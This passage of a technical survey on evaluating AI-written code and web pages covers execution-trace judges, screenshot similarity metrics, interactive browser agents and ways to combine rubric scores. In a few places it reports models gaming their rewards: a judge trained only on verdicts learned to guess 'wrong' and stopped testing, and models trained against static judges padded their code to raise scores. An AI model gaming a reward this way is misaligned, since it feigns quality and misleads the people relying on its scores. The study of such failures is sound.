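This shows where the fault is, since the 9 is never added. A language model then retells the trace in plain words. It is told that the code may not do what its names suggest, and that it must follow the trace even where the program is wrong. These retellings are meant to train models to predict what code will do, but the same format would suit a judge.

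*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that receives traces and the task description but not the source code. The system feeds the program an attack containing a distinctive marker. If the marker appears in a command the program tries to run, an attacker's input could reach that command too. The judge must base its verdict on what happened and may not guess what the code contains. Reassuring comments in the source therefore can't influence the verdict, but the judge can't assess style or detect faults that the attack didn't trigger.

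### When there are no tests

Most one-sentence requests come without tests. The method in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) generates inputs, runs the code on them and asks a model whether each output fits the specification. Checking an output is easier for the model than predicting the correct one, especially when the output is a complicated object.

Another approach compares several programs that a model has written for the same request. If two programs give different answers to the same input, and only one answer can be right, at least one program is wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2026) reports that such disagreements identify about two-thirds of incorrect programs, with no false alarms on the average task. The method can't detect a mistake that all the programs share.

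A judge can also write its own tests, but it has to run them. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2026) found that superficial features such as variable names and comments bias judges, even when the prompt tells them to write test cases before scoring.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, gave a judge a sandbox for running its own tests on programs from programming contests. If the judge rejects a program, it must supply a counterexample, an input that makes the program fail. A separate system checks that the problem's rules allow the input and that the program fails on it.

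The table gives results for three versions of the same judge, Qwen3.6-35B. The first column shows how often each version produced a working counterexample for a faulty program, and the other two show how often its verdicts were right on problems from USACO, an American programming contest.

| Version of the judge | Counterexample works | Right verdict, easier problems | Right verdict, harder problems |
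|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads the code | 16.1% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Can run its own tests | 40.6% | 85.6% | 65.3% |
| Can run its own tests, after training | 62.7% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Two-thirds of the USACO programs were faulty, so a judge that rejected every program would be right about 67% of the time. The judge that only read the code did no better than that. On the harder problems, the sandbox helped the judge find many more counterexamples but hardly changed the accuracy of its verdicts.

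This is probably because the judge relied too much on tests that its candidates passed. A counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but a program can still be faulty when the judge finds none. On another set of hard problems, where every program was faulty, the judge rejected 88% of the programs by reading alone and only 67% with the sandbox.

Training improved both kinds of result, but only after Deng and colleagues changed the reward. At first they rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the judge could do well by guessing "wrong", and it almost stopped running tests. They then gave it 0.05 points for correctly rejecting a program and another 0.75 for an input that broke it. In two cases, the trained judge broke a program that had passed all the official tests.

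A sandbox doesn't make up for a weak model. Claude Opus 4.8 produced working counterexamples for 75.7% of the faulty programs without running anything, compared with 62.7% for the trained judge. Deng and colleagues didn't test Opus with a sandbox, so it isn't clear how much running code would help a judge that already reads code this well.

Running code can also show when a judge has wrongly rejected a correct program. Jin and Chen run both the original program and the judge's proposed fix on the same tests, including extra ones based on the specification. If the original passes them all, the judge's objection was probably unfounded.

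These methods depend on knowing which inputs the code should be expected to handle. Deng and colleagues hired experienced competitive programmers to write a validator for each USACO problem, a program that checks whether an input follows the problem's rules. An ordinary request doesn't come with such rules. A judge could crash even a correct version of `total` by passing it prices as text, and someone would then have to decide whether the page could ever pass it text.

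## Judging how a page looks

Evaluators use screenshots for two different tasks. In the first, the model has to write code that reproduces a designer's drawing of a page, and a program can measure much of its accuracy by comparing a screenshot of the result with the drawing. In the second, the user gives only a written request, such as "build a book review page". There is no image to compare with, so a judge has to decide whether the result looks good and suits the request.

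### Measuring a match

In *Design2Code*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a model screenshots of 484 real web pages, with placeholders in place of photos and videos, and had it write code to copy each page. They then rendered the code and compared the new screenshot with the original. They compared screenshots rather than code partly because a small change in the code can greatly alter how the page looks.

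Their broadest measure is CLIP similarity. CLIP is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. The program covers any text it detects, reshapes both screenshots into squares, and measures how close their embeddings are. A score near 1 means the pages look much alike overall.

Four finer measures compare the pages piece by piece. A program finds the blocks of text in each screenshot and pairs them so that the wording of the pairs agrees as closely as possible. It then calculates:

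- **Block-match:** the total area of the paired blocks divided by the total area of all blocks, counting both pages. Missing text and invented text both lower it.
- **Text:** twice the number of characters that a pair shares, divided by the total number of characters in the pair.
- **Position:** 1 minus the horizontal or vertical distance between the centres of a pair, whichever is larger, as a fraction of the page.
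- **Colour:** how similar the text colours of a pair look, by a formula based on human colour vision.

Suppose the design for the book review page has a heading, a genre menu and a column of reviews, with areas of 20, 10 and 70. The generated page omits the menu and puts the heading 30% of the way across the page instead of in the middle, but otherwise matches the design. The paired blocks have a total area of 90 on each page, so block-match is 180/190, or about 95%. The heading scores 0.8 for position and the reviews score 1, so the average is 0.9. The missing menu doesn't affect the text, position or colour scores, because they cover only paired blocks.

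### A high score for a page with most of its text missing

An example from Si and colleagues shows how much CLIP similarity can miss. A model's first attempt at a page scored only 0.48 on block-match because it left out text, but it scored 0.87 on CLIP similarity. After the model compared its page with the original and restored the text, block-match rose to 1.00 but CLIP similarity rose only to 0.91. If missing blocks account for the whole shortfall in block-match, the first attempt lacked about two-thirds of the original's text by area. Someone who saw only the CLIP score would have had no reason to suspect this, since GPT-4V's average over the whole test set was also 0.87.

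This is partly because the text is covered up before the comparison, and partly because the embedding is a coarse summary of a page. Across all the study's models and prompts, average CLIP similarity ranged only from 78% to 90%, while average block-match ranged from 12% to 93%. The same thing happens with infographics. *IGenBench* (2026) describes two image models that both scored 0.80 on CLIP similarity but differed by more than 55 percentage points in the share of specific checks their images passed.

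Reshaping a long page into a square also blurs its details. *Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) avoids this by cutting each page into overlapping tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and using a newer embedding model to compare them. This should catch smaller faults, though the result is still a single number that doesn't indicate what is wrong.

Si and colleagues also asked people which of two generated pages looked more like the original, with five people judging each pair. They then predicted the majority's choice from the differences in the five scores, and were right 79.9% of the time on held-out examples. Position and block-match had the largest weights (0.76 and 0.74), followed by CLIP similarity (0.49) and colour (0.35). Text similarity had a negative weight (−0.35), so with the other scores equal, the page with the closer text match was predicted to be less likely to be chosen.

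Si and colleagues infer that people attend more to layout, colour and whether the content is present than to the content's details. That is plausible, but the negative weight on text similarity may be a statistical accident. The commercial models all scored above 94% on this measure, so it varied little among them, and it tends to rise and fall with block-match.

### Current scores, and what they leave out

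*MulFCoder* (2026) still tests models on Design2Code's 484 pages, and *ComUICoder* (2026) uses the benchmark's measures. But GPT-4o already scored 93% on block-match in the original study, so the pages no longer distinguish well between good models.

*TaoD2C-Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and more recent test, with 2,861 designs from 17 commercial platforms. Its main visual score comes from *1D-Bench* (2026). Half of the score is image similarity, 30% depends on whether the design's elements are present, and 20% depends on their layout. The score pairs text blocks by wording, position and size, whereas Design2Code used wording alone.

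The benchmark also scores the code itself. Two front-end engineers marked what each design requires, such as a particular button from the company's component library or a row of items that spreads to fill the available space. They marked other choices as optional, so code can differ from a single reference answer without losing points. The table gives the results on 421 designs. The last four columns are F1 scores against the engineers' requirements.

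| Model | Visual score | Component type | Grouping | Alignment | Positioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.8 | 62.5 | 56.8 | 30.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.5 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 26.4 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.1 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 27.5 | 33.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.4 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 27.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 57.7 | 55.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 20.1 | 29.5 |
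| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.8 | 59.9 | 54.8 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.4 | 31.6 | 30.5 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

A visual score of 86 and an F1 of 31 are on different scales, so the gap between them means little by itself. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that a visual score can miss improvements in the code. When Shi and colleagues gave the models the engineers' requirements, GPT-5.4's code came much closer to what the engineers wanted. Its alignment score rose from 27.5 to 49.4 and its positioning score from 33.4 to 58.4, but its visual score barely changed, from 85.1 to 85.0.

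A model can fix every element at exact coordinates and produce a perfect screenshot, but the layout may break when someone adds a longer book title. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) warns that a visually close result can be structurally wrong, and that papers use so many different measures that results from one rarely transfer to another.

A language model can also judge the match directly. *UI2Code^N* (2025) gives o4-mini both screenshots and has it score their similarity from 0 to 100. But even a perfect similarity score wouldn't measure design quality. Si and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4V's pages with the originals, without saying which was which. The participants judged 49% of GPT-4V's pages close enough to replace the original, and they preferred the design of GPT-4V's page in 64% of cases.

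### Screenshots and a checklist

When there is no design to copy, the judge usually gets screenshots and a checklist for the request. *ArtifactsBench* (2025) applies this method to 1,825 requests for web apps, games, simulations, drawings and other visual programs. A language model drafted ten checklist items for each request, and people revised them. Five concern what a user can see, such as the layout, and five concern the code, such as how well it handles unexpected input. The judge gives each item up to 10 points.

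The judge sees the code and three screenshots. The paper mostly describes the screenshots as taken before, during and after a scripted interaction, but its limitations section refers to screenshots at fixed intervals. Fixed-interval screenshots could show an animation moving, but they would show a genre filter working only if a script had selected a genre.

To check the judge, front-end engineers scored pages from six models on 280 requests without seeing the judge's marks. The six pages for each request form 15 pairs, and the agreement rate is the share of pairs that the judge and the engineers put in the same order.

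| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | Agreement with engineers |
|---|---|
| Code and several screenshots | 91.0% |
| Code and one screenshot | 87.1% |
| Code and a written description of the screenshots | 81.7% |
| Code alone | 79.1% |
| Screenshots alone | 74.9% |
| Written description alone | 70.6% |

The first screenshot added 8 points, and the others added another 4. Two weaker judges, o4-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also gained about 3 points when given several screenshots instead of one. A written description gave Gemini only a small part of the benefit, which suggests the judge was using details that are hard to put into words.

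The judge's ranking of models also resembled the one from human votes on WebDev Arena. The two were 94.4% consistent, based on how far each model's position differed between them. If 0% stands for the largest possible difference, a random order would score about 33%. One small exception was o3-mini, which the judge ranked higher than voters did. The paper attributes this to qualities of its code, such as robustness, that voters may undervalue, though most voters probably never saw those qualities.

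The 91% may be somewhat inflated, because many pairs would have had an obvious winner if the six models differed widely in ability. *AesCode* (2026), a paper on training models to write code with attractive output, gives some support for this. Its checklist judge agreed with people's choices in 80.7% of comparisons overall, and more often when the two scores were further apart. On single checklist items, the judge agreed with the human majority 93.3% of the time. Judges and people may therefore largely agree about the individual features of a page but disagree about which matter most.

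### WebCoderBench's 24 measures

Liu and colleagues rely more on fixed formulas. WebCoderBench, which they presented in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing, has 1,572 user requirements collected from an online service. It gives each page 24 scores from 0 to 100, of which only four use a screenshot:

| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| General visual experience | A language model rates the look of the page and whether it suits the content |
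| Layout consistency | A program finds the edges of the elements and counts alignment errors |
| Layout sparsity | A program finds the largest empty rectangle |
| Visual harmony | A program extracts the main colours and scores them by fixed rules |

The formulas are easy to repeat, but they build in somebody's taste. If the largest empty rectangle covers e percent of the page, the sparsity score is

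$$10\sqrt{100 - e}$$

so a page with a rectangle covering 36% gets 80, and one with 75% gets 50. One of the requests is for a work timer with a "minimalist design". A good answer might well leave three-quarters of the page empty, and it would lose half the marks for doing what the user asked.

A separate measure, visual alignment, is whether the page has the look the user requested. GPT-5 judges this from the code, without seeing the rendered page. This works well for the timer's main colour, because the request gives its exact code, #B52B2D, which the judge can search for. But it would be easier to judge from a picture whether the design is minimalist.

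The visual measures also give conflicting results. GPT-5-Codex came first on general visual experience, one standard deviation above the average, but scored slightly below average on layout consistency and visual harmony. Without human ratings of the same pages, it is hard to know which result to believe.

To combine the 24 scores, Liu and colleagues used the weights from their survey, such as 9.0% for visual quality. Participants also ranked the measures within each aspect. A measure's final weight is its share of the aspect multiplied by the weight of the aspect, so a measure with a third of visual quality would count for 3% of the total. Each raw score x is first converted to a z-score,

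$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average for that measure and σ is its standard deviation. If pages average 60 on a measure with a standard deviation of 10, a page that scores 75 has a z-score of 1.5. At a weight of 3%, this adds 0.045 to its total.

The conversion prevents a measure from dominating because its scores vary widely, which was a problem with the mixture of correctness and style in SWE-IF. But it can magnify trivial differences. If nearly all pages score between 94 and 96 on one measure, a one-point gap that nobody would notice may count as much as a ten-point gap on another measure. Some measures also apply to very few pages. The measure of icon consistency gave no score for at least 1,377 of the 1,572 pages from each language model, mostly because there were no icons to compare.

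Human preferences enter the total only through the survey. Liu and colleagues inspected 50 results from each formula and ran the language-model measures three times on 50 requests to see whether the scores were stable. Neither check tests the totals against people's ratings of the pages, so WebCoderBench has no agreement rate to compare with the 91% from ArtifactsBench.

### The Qwen team's judge

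*The Verification Horizon*, from June 2026, describes a judge for front-end code. The judge receives the source, any error messages from the browser, and up to three views of the page. The first shows what a visitor sees on arrival, the second shows the full length of the page, and the third shows the page after a tool has opened its tabs, accordions and other hidden parts.

The checklists average 25.9 items per task. About 38% of the items concern function, and 26% concern visual appearance or layout. The judge scores each item from 0 to 10 and is told to give a partly finished feature at most 7 and to choose the lower score when in doubt. According to the Qwen team, well-designed rubrics made human raters less likely to favour pages that looked impressive but didn't work.

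The team compared the judge with human ratings on 671 tasks and eight models. Eight models make 28 pairs. The counts in the second column follow from the published rank correlations, assuming no two models tied.

| Judge model and prompt | Model pairs in the same order as people | Spearman correlation | "Battle agreement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 24 of 28 | 0.810 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 24 of 28 | 0.810 | 41.4% |
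| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 25 of 28 | 0.905 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 25 of 28 | 0.905 | 36.1% |

"Battle agreement" probably means the share of comparisons in which the judge and the people agreed. The total of 15,698 comparisons fits this reading, since comparing eight models in pairs on 671 tasks would give at most 18,788. Random guessing among three labels would agree about 33% of the time, so these figures look very low.

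Ties may explain some of it. Two pages will rarely get exactly the same total from 26 marks, so if people called many pairs a tie, the judge would have got nearly all of those wrong. Even so, the judge does much better at ranking models, where errors on single pages can average out. Someone could use it to rank models with some confidence, but these results give little reason to trust its choice between two particular pages.

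### Screenshot, code or both

Li and colleagues measured what each kind of evidence contributes by giving five judges the first screenshot of each page, the source code, or both. These are the agreement rates with WebDevJudge's human labels in pairwise judging, with ties included:

| Judge | Screenshot only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.55% | 69.57% | 70.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.48% | 67.58% | 70.18% |
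| GPT-4o | 59.79% | 67.43% | 67.74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.63% | 64.68% | 66.36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.08% | 64.53% | 65.75% |

In pairwise judging, each judge did best with both the code and the screenshot, but adding the screenshot to the code improved results by only 1.3 points on average. For GPT-4.1, the net difference was five pairs out of 654. In pointwise judging, three of the five judges did slightly worse with the screenshot added.

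Screenshots add surprisingly little when judging web pages, possibly because Li and colleagues removed pages that failed to deploy or rendered blank before they tested any judge. A screenshot should help most with those pages, because it makes the failure obvious even when the cause is one faulty line in code that otherwise looks sensible. Such failures are common on WebDev Arena, where they help explain the many "both bad" votes. Li and colleagues didn't test the judges on the removed pages, so this explanation for the small benefit of screenshots is an inference. Repeating the comparison with those pages included would test it.

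The choice of requests probably matters too. WebDevJudge favours interactive pages, and its raters normally put function ahead of looks, so many labels depended on things that a first screenshot can't show. A model can also partly work out what the page will look like from the text, colours and sizes in the code.

The larger gain in ArtifactsBench is consistent with the first explanation, because ArtifactsBench screened only its requests, while Li and colleagues also screened the generated pages. But the gain could also be larger because ArtifactsBench includes drawings and games, and because its judge saw more than the opening screen. BigCodeReward found an intermediate gain, averaging 3.4 points on web design, when judges saw the program's output.

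### What one screenshot can't show

A screenshot of the book review page might show a link for each book, but it can't show whether the links work. The source code may contain a finished page for every book, but visitors can't open those pages if the links have the wrong address. *WebCraftBench* (2026) warns that judges working from code and first screens may give credit for functions that users can't reach.

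Menus hide their contents in the same way. The Qwen team's third view helps with tabs and accordions, which a tool can open without knowing what the page is for. It helps less with content that depends on a particular action, such as the warning that should appear when someone submits a review without a star rating. A judge that clicks through the page can check for that warning.

Several screenshots can show that an animation started and finished, but not whether it stuttered in between. The Qwen team lists animation smoothness among the qualities that current evaluators struggle to judge, even when they operate the page.

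Finally, a screenshot shows the page at only one screen size. ArtifactsBench uses 1024 by 768 pixels, and a page that fits there may be far too wide for a phone. WebCoderBench checks for this separately by loading the page on a simulated iPhone 12 Pro and taking off one point for every pixel that extends past the side of the screen, so a page that is 100 pixels too wide gets zero. This check measures only width, so a page can get full marks even if its genre menu covers the first review.

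## Testing how a page behaves

Most interactive judges have three parts: a planner that turns the request into test cases, an agent that carries them out in a browser, and a summarizer that turns the results into a verdict.

Li and colleagues built a judge of this kind for WebDevJudge. The plan is the rubric tree for each request. The agent is UI-TARS-1.5, a 2025 ByteDance model that operates a computer using screenshots. At each step it writes a short thought and one action, such as a click at given coordinates, and a program performs the action and returns a new screenshot. The agent gets up to 5 steps for a simple interaction and 15 for a complex one. The summarizer calculates the pass rate of each branch of the tree and adds them up with the usual weights.

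### One test of the genre filter

One leaf in the tree for the book review page is "selecting a genre leaves only books of that genre". On candidate B, the attractive page with the broken filter, the test might go like this:

1. The agent finds the genre menu in the screenshot and clicks it.
2. The next screenshot shows the open menu, and the agent clicks "mystery".
3. The menu now reads "mystery", but the list still includes a cookbook and two romances.
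4. The agent reports that the filter doesn't work, and the leaf fails.

*GUITestScape* (2026) evaluates agents that test Android apps, scoring them separately on reaching a defect, triggering it and detecting it. To catch B's defect, the agent has to reach the menu, choose a genre and notice that the list hasn't changed. If it doesn't notice, B passes a test it should have failed.

The opposite mistake can do more damage. Suppose the agent tests candidate A, the plain page that works, but clicks just beside the menu and concludes that the filter is broken. A then fails all three dynamic leaves and the intention leaf about narrowing the books by genre. Its score falls from 100% to 58%, below B's 81%, so the judge prefers the wrong page.

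### No better than reading the code

The interactive judge agreed with people on 60.55% of WebDevJudge's 654 pairs, with ties included. GPT-4.1 agreed on 60.86%, two pairs more, by scoring each page separately from its code and one screenshot.

Even this comparison gives the agent an advantage, because GPT-4.1 was using the five-point criteria, which work badly when a judge sees one page at a time. With the rubric tree, GPT-4.1 reached 65.0%, about 4.5 points higher than the agent using the same criteria, even though GPT-4.1 never interacted with the page.

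The agent did worst on games and apps, where it agreed with people 58.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4.1 using the five-point criteria. This may be because an agent that stops to study a screenshot after every action can't keep up with a fast game. In the category that includes simulations, digital tools and clones of existing sites, the agent was ahead, 63.8% to 59.9%.

### Two kinds of error

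Li and colleagues made WebDevJudge-Unit, a set of 502 single checks, to find out where the judges go wrong. Each check gives an action and its expected result, and annotators tried it on the live page. They found that 279 of the features worked and 223 didn't. In the table, low precision means that a judge passed broken features, and low recall means that it failed working ones. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

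| | UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | GPT-4.1, reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 82.4% | 72.1% |
| Recall | 70.3% | 90.0% |
| Working features wrongly failed | 83 of 279 | 28 of 279 |
| Broken features wrongly passed | 42 of 223 | 97 of 223 |
| Accuracy | 75.1% | 75.1% |

Each judge made 125 mistakes, but of different kinds. The agent often marked working features as broken because it couldn't operate them. In one case it missed a "regenerate" button that was in the screenshot and reported that the task was impossible. GPT-4.1 tended to pass a feature if it found code that looked relevant. This mistake is easy to make on about 36% of the broken features, where the element is on the page but does nothing, like B's filter.

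A few of the checks are faulty. One passes only if scrolling up through a chat logs the user out. Unreasonable expectations like this account for about 5% of the features marked as broken.

### Accepting either verdict

Li and colleagues combined the two methods. For the dynamic leaves, they counted a check as passed if either the agent or the code-reading model passed it. For the rest, they used the code-reading model alone. Agreement with people rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

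Each gain is about eight pairs, which could be chance. The gains appear with both models, but both combinations used the same agent, so this adds little confirmation.

The rule can only turn fails into passes, so it can raise recall but can't reject a broken feature that the code-reading model has already passed. If GPT-4.1 wrongly passes B's filter, the filter will still pass even if the agent clicks on it and reports that nothing happens.

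On the 502 checks, the combined judge would wrongly pass at least the 97 broken features that GPT-4.1 passed. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, it would wrongly pass about 121 features and wrongly fail about 8. The total of about 129 mistakes is slightly more than either method makes alone. Requiring both to pass would give about 121 mistakes, which is hardly better. A more promising approach is to work out which of the failures the agent reports are real.

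### Was it the page or the agent?

*DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that passes and failures are different kinds of evidence. A feature works if there is some way to use it, so one success normally shows that it works, while a failed attempt only rules out the particular actions the agent tried.

Their method therefore investigates each failure. A language model reads the record of the attempt and picks a step to restart from. It also picks the likeliest cause: a misplaced click, content that was out of view, faulty reasoning or an unstable page. The agent can then make further attempts of three kinds:

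- It can try another route to the same goal, such as opening the genre menu from the keyboard.
- It can reveal more of the page by scrolling or opening menus.
- It can repeat the action under much the same conditions. Another failure here counts more heavily against the page than a failure of the other two kinds.

The method starts with whichever attempt should best distinguish a fault in the page from a mistake by the agent.

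In one test, the agent had to upvote a post in a particular forum. It failed on the site's homepage, and a plain retry failed there in almost the same way. The new method identified the cause as too little exploration of the site and sent the agent to look further. The agent found a post, clicked, and saw the count go from 1500 to 1501.

Across two benchmarks, the method recovered 46% to 62% of the working features that an agent had wrongly marked as failures, while various ways of retrying recovered 18% to 46%. Accuracy on WebDevJudge-Unit rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. Like the either-passes rule, the method only reconsiders failures, so it can't catch a broken feature that the agent passed the first time. But it overturns a failure based on further attempts to use the page, rather than on whether the code looks right.

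### Carrying out tests and thinking of them

Some interactive judges are reported to be much more accurate. *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes AppEvalPilot, which takes a description of an app and a list of its intended features. It writes about 15 to 20 test cases, runs them and marks each as pass, fail or uncertain. It uses both screenshots and the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on screen, so it doesn't have to find every button in the screenshots.

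Bian and colleagues tested AppEvalPilot on 49 apps made with Lovable, a service that builds apps from a description. Three professional testers ran the same test cases, and AppEvalPilot's verdicts matched theirs 92% of the time. Verdicts from Browser-Use, a general web agent, matched them 76% of the time. AppEvalPilot's scores for features correlated with the testers' scores at 0.85. On average, scores from a model that only read the code were 2.8 times as far from the testers' scores as AppEvalPilot's, and scores based on appearance were 3.3 times as far. AppEvalPilot took about nine minutes per app.

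The 92% probably isn't typical. Hong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on AppEvalPilot, later ran it with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, and its accuracy on the same benchmark was below 79%. They may have used different apps or test cases, but then the result depends heavily on which ones a researcher picks.

Other judges have also done well on checks they were given. *GLM-5* (2026) describes one that agreed with experts on 94% of 130 items, and most of the disagreements were about visual quality. In *Vision2Web* (2026), an agent judged 218 of 250 items (87%) correctly.

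Agents do far worse when they also have to decide what to test. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 web apps and the instructions for building them, but no checklist, so the agents had to write their own tests and then find the defects. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models, with an F1 score of 26.4%. It found a third of the defects, and only about a quarter of the defects it reported were real.

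The models missed defects partly because they left out tests. They covered 76% to 83% of the checks on ordinary functions, but only 40% to 54% of those on unstated constraints, such as a rule that two people can't book the same meeting room at the same time. But GPT-5.1 covered 63% of all the checks and still found only a third of the defects, so it probably tested many broken features without noticing the fault. None of these models is newer than early 2026.

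### Results with newer agents

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent study that used Code Arena votes from July 2026. It kept 6,858 pairs of sites that had built successfully and that voters had used for one to ten minutes. It excluded ties, so guessing would score 50%. An agent running GPT 5.6 Luna took up to 30 actions on each site, and a judge then received the recording.

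With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement with voters was 65.6% from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with the recording as well. The screenshot accounted for more than half of the gain. With GPT 5.6 Luna as the judge, neither the screenshot nor the recording made a significant difference. Chi and colleagues suspect that this model is strong on code but can't make much use of images.

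They also trained models to predict votes from recordings alone, without any code, and compared three ways of making the recordings:

| How the site was operated | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| The agent looks at the page after every action | 70.1% |
| The agent plans all its actions in advance | 69.0% |
| A program clicks on visible controls at random | 68.0% |

Careful interaction is better, but random clicking comes close. A separate experiment on games may help explain why, since much of the benefit came from seeing any activity in the game. A model that saw only the first frame of each recording agreed with voters 64.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26.

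Votes may not be the best test of an interactive judge, since people can prefer a page for its looks. Chi and colleagues therefore also collected 412 requirements for games from complaints users made while building the games. For example, if a user complained that the player fell through platforms, the requirement was that the player can stand on them. The table shows how often GPT 5.6 Sol correctly judged whether the requirements were met.

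| Requirements | Reading the code | Also playing the game |
|---|---|---|
| 323 broken | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| 89 working | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two rates | 77.0% | 81.6% |

The paper's main result is a rise from 77.0% to 81.6%. Those figures give the two rates equal weight, although most of the requirements were broken. If every requirement counts equally, the judge was right about 69% of the time when judging from the code and 76% after playing.

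Newer agents seem much less likely to mark a working feature as broken because of their own mistakes. UI-TARS-1.5 wrongly failed 30% of working features, while GPT 5.6 Sol wrongly failed or couldn't verify 8%. However, the two figures come from different tests, and Sol could read the code as well as interact with the page. Sol still missed more than a quarter of the faults that users had complained about.

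Playing the game also helped GPT 5.6 Luna repair its own work. It fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts when it could play the game to check each repair, compared with 55.4% when it could only read the code.

### Training against a judge

Developers also use judges to train models, by rewarding code that scores highly. The judge's errors matter more here, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the model's score, whether or not it improves the page.

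Besides its static judge, the Qwen team built an interactive one to test how a page behaves, and *The Verification Horizon* describes both. The team decided against an agent that looks at the page after every action, because it was too expensive and its mistakes might accumulate. Instead, a planner writes the whole list of actions at once, using the request and a description of the page's elements. For the book review page, the list might be to open the genre menu, choose "mystery", scroll down and then choose "all genres". A program carries out the list in a browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages. A judge model then scores the source code and frames from the recording against a checklist.

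The weakness of this design is that the planner can't react to changes on the page. If choosing a genre makes an "apply" button appear, the list won't include a click on it, and a working filter may seem broken. Chi and colleagues' comparison suggests that planning in advance lowers agreement with voters by only about a point.

When the Qwen team trained models with static judges, the models wrote longer and longer code, which raised their scores without a matching improvement in the pages. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the models did better on test tasks. Longer code can make a page seem more complete to a reader, but a recording doesn't show extra code that has no effect on screen. The interactive judge also sees the source, so it isn't fully protected from this effect.

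The team also used the interactive judge to choose training examples, keeping the best of four attempts at each task. After training on these, an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus improved from 78 to 84 on the team's human evaluation. Its rating on the team's automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the version before this training. The human evaluation is the better evidence, because the interactive judge also scores the automated benchmark. But the team doesn't report results for the same procedure with a static judge, so some of the gain may come just from training on the better attempts.

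Chi and colleagues measured the effect on length more directly. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B with a reward model given code, and another with a reward model given only recordings of random clicking. The copy trained on recordings wrote 35.7% less code, and 11.5% of its sites failed to build, compared with 18.7% for the other. Each copy predictably scored higher with its own reward model, so code length and build failures are more informative. An automated judge also gave the copy trained on recordings a win rate 6.7 points higher than the original model's among sites that built. The training left out games because random clicking isn't enough to play them.

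## Combining the findings into one verdict

A judge that has run the tests, looked at the screenshots and clicked through both pages may have a separate finding on each of twenty criteria. It still has to decide which program is better. If one candidate leads on every criterion, almost any rule will choose it, so the rule matters mainly when the findings conflict, as they do for the two book review pages. Suppose a judge has scored the pages on four qualities:

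| Quality | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Appearance | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Clarity of the code | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Documentation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A is the plain page that works, and B is the attractive page with the broken filter. B's code is also tidier, apart from that fault.

### Adding up the scores

The usual rule is a weighted sum:

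$$A = 0.4(0.9) + 0.3(0.5) + 0.2(0.6) + 0.1(0.5) = 0.68$$

$$B = 0.4(0.5) + 0.3(0.95) + 0.2(0.9) + 0.1(0.9) = 0.755$$

B wins even though its main feature doesn't work and function has the largest weight. It falls 0.16 behind on function but gains 0.135 on appearance, 0.06 on clarity and 0.04 on documentation.

A higher weight on function would reverse the result. If the other three weights stay in the same proportion, A averages 0.533 on those qualities and B averages 0.925. With a weight of w on function, A wins when

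$$0.9w + 0.533(1-w) > 0.5w + 0.925(1-w)$$

which means that w must be more than about 0.495. Someone who gives function a weight of 0.45 and someone who gives it 0.5 would therefore choose different pages from identical scores, and few people could say which of the two weights is theirs.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to pages that meet one criterion and 0.1 to pages that don't, but gives 0.6 and 0.5 on another criterion. The first criterion then moves the total eight times as much as the second. The mixture of correctness and style in SWE-IF had a similar problem. Equal weights also treat a doubtful verdict like a near-certain one, so *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) proposes weighting each criterion by the judge's confidence. Some scores may deserve hardly any weight,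 since *Themis* (2026) reports that existing reward models often score code on efficiency and security no better than at random.

Fine adjustments to the weights may not matter much, though. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four weighting schemes on the same criteria and verdicts, including some that added up scores branch by branch in a rubric tree. The share of pairs judged correctly ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. The data came from RubricBench and a medical benchmark, so only a small part of it concerned code. All four schemes were weighted sums, so the study didn't test whether a different kind of rule would help.

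### Making function a gate

A gate is a minimum that a candidate must reach before its other scores count. With a gate of 0.6 on function, B is eliminated and A wins. This fits the common view that good documentation can't make up for a broken filter.

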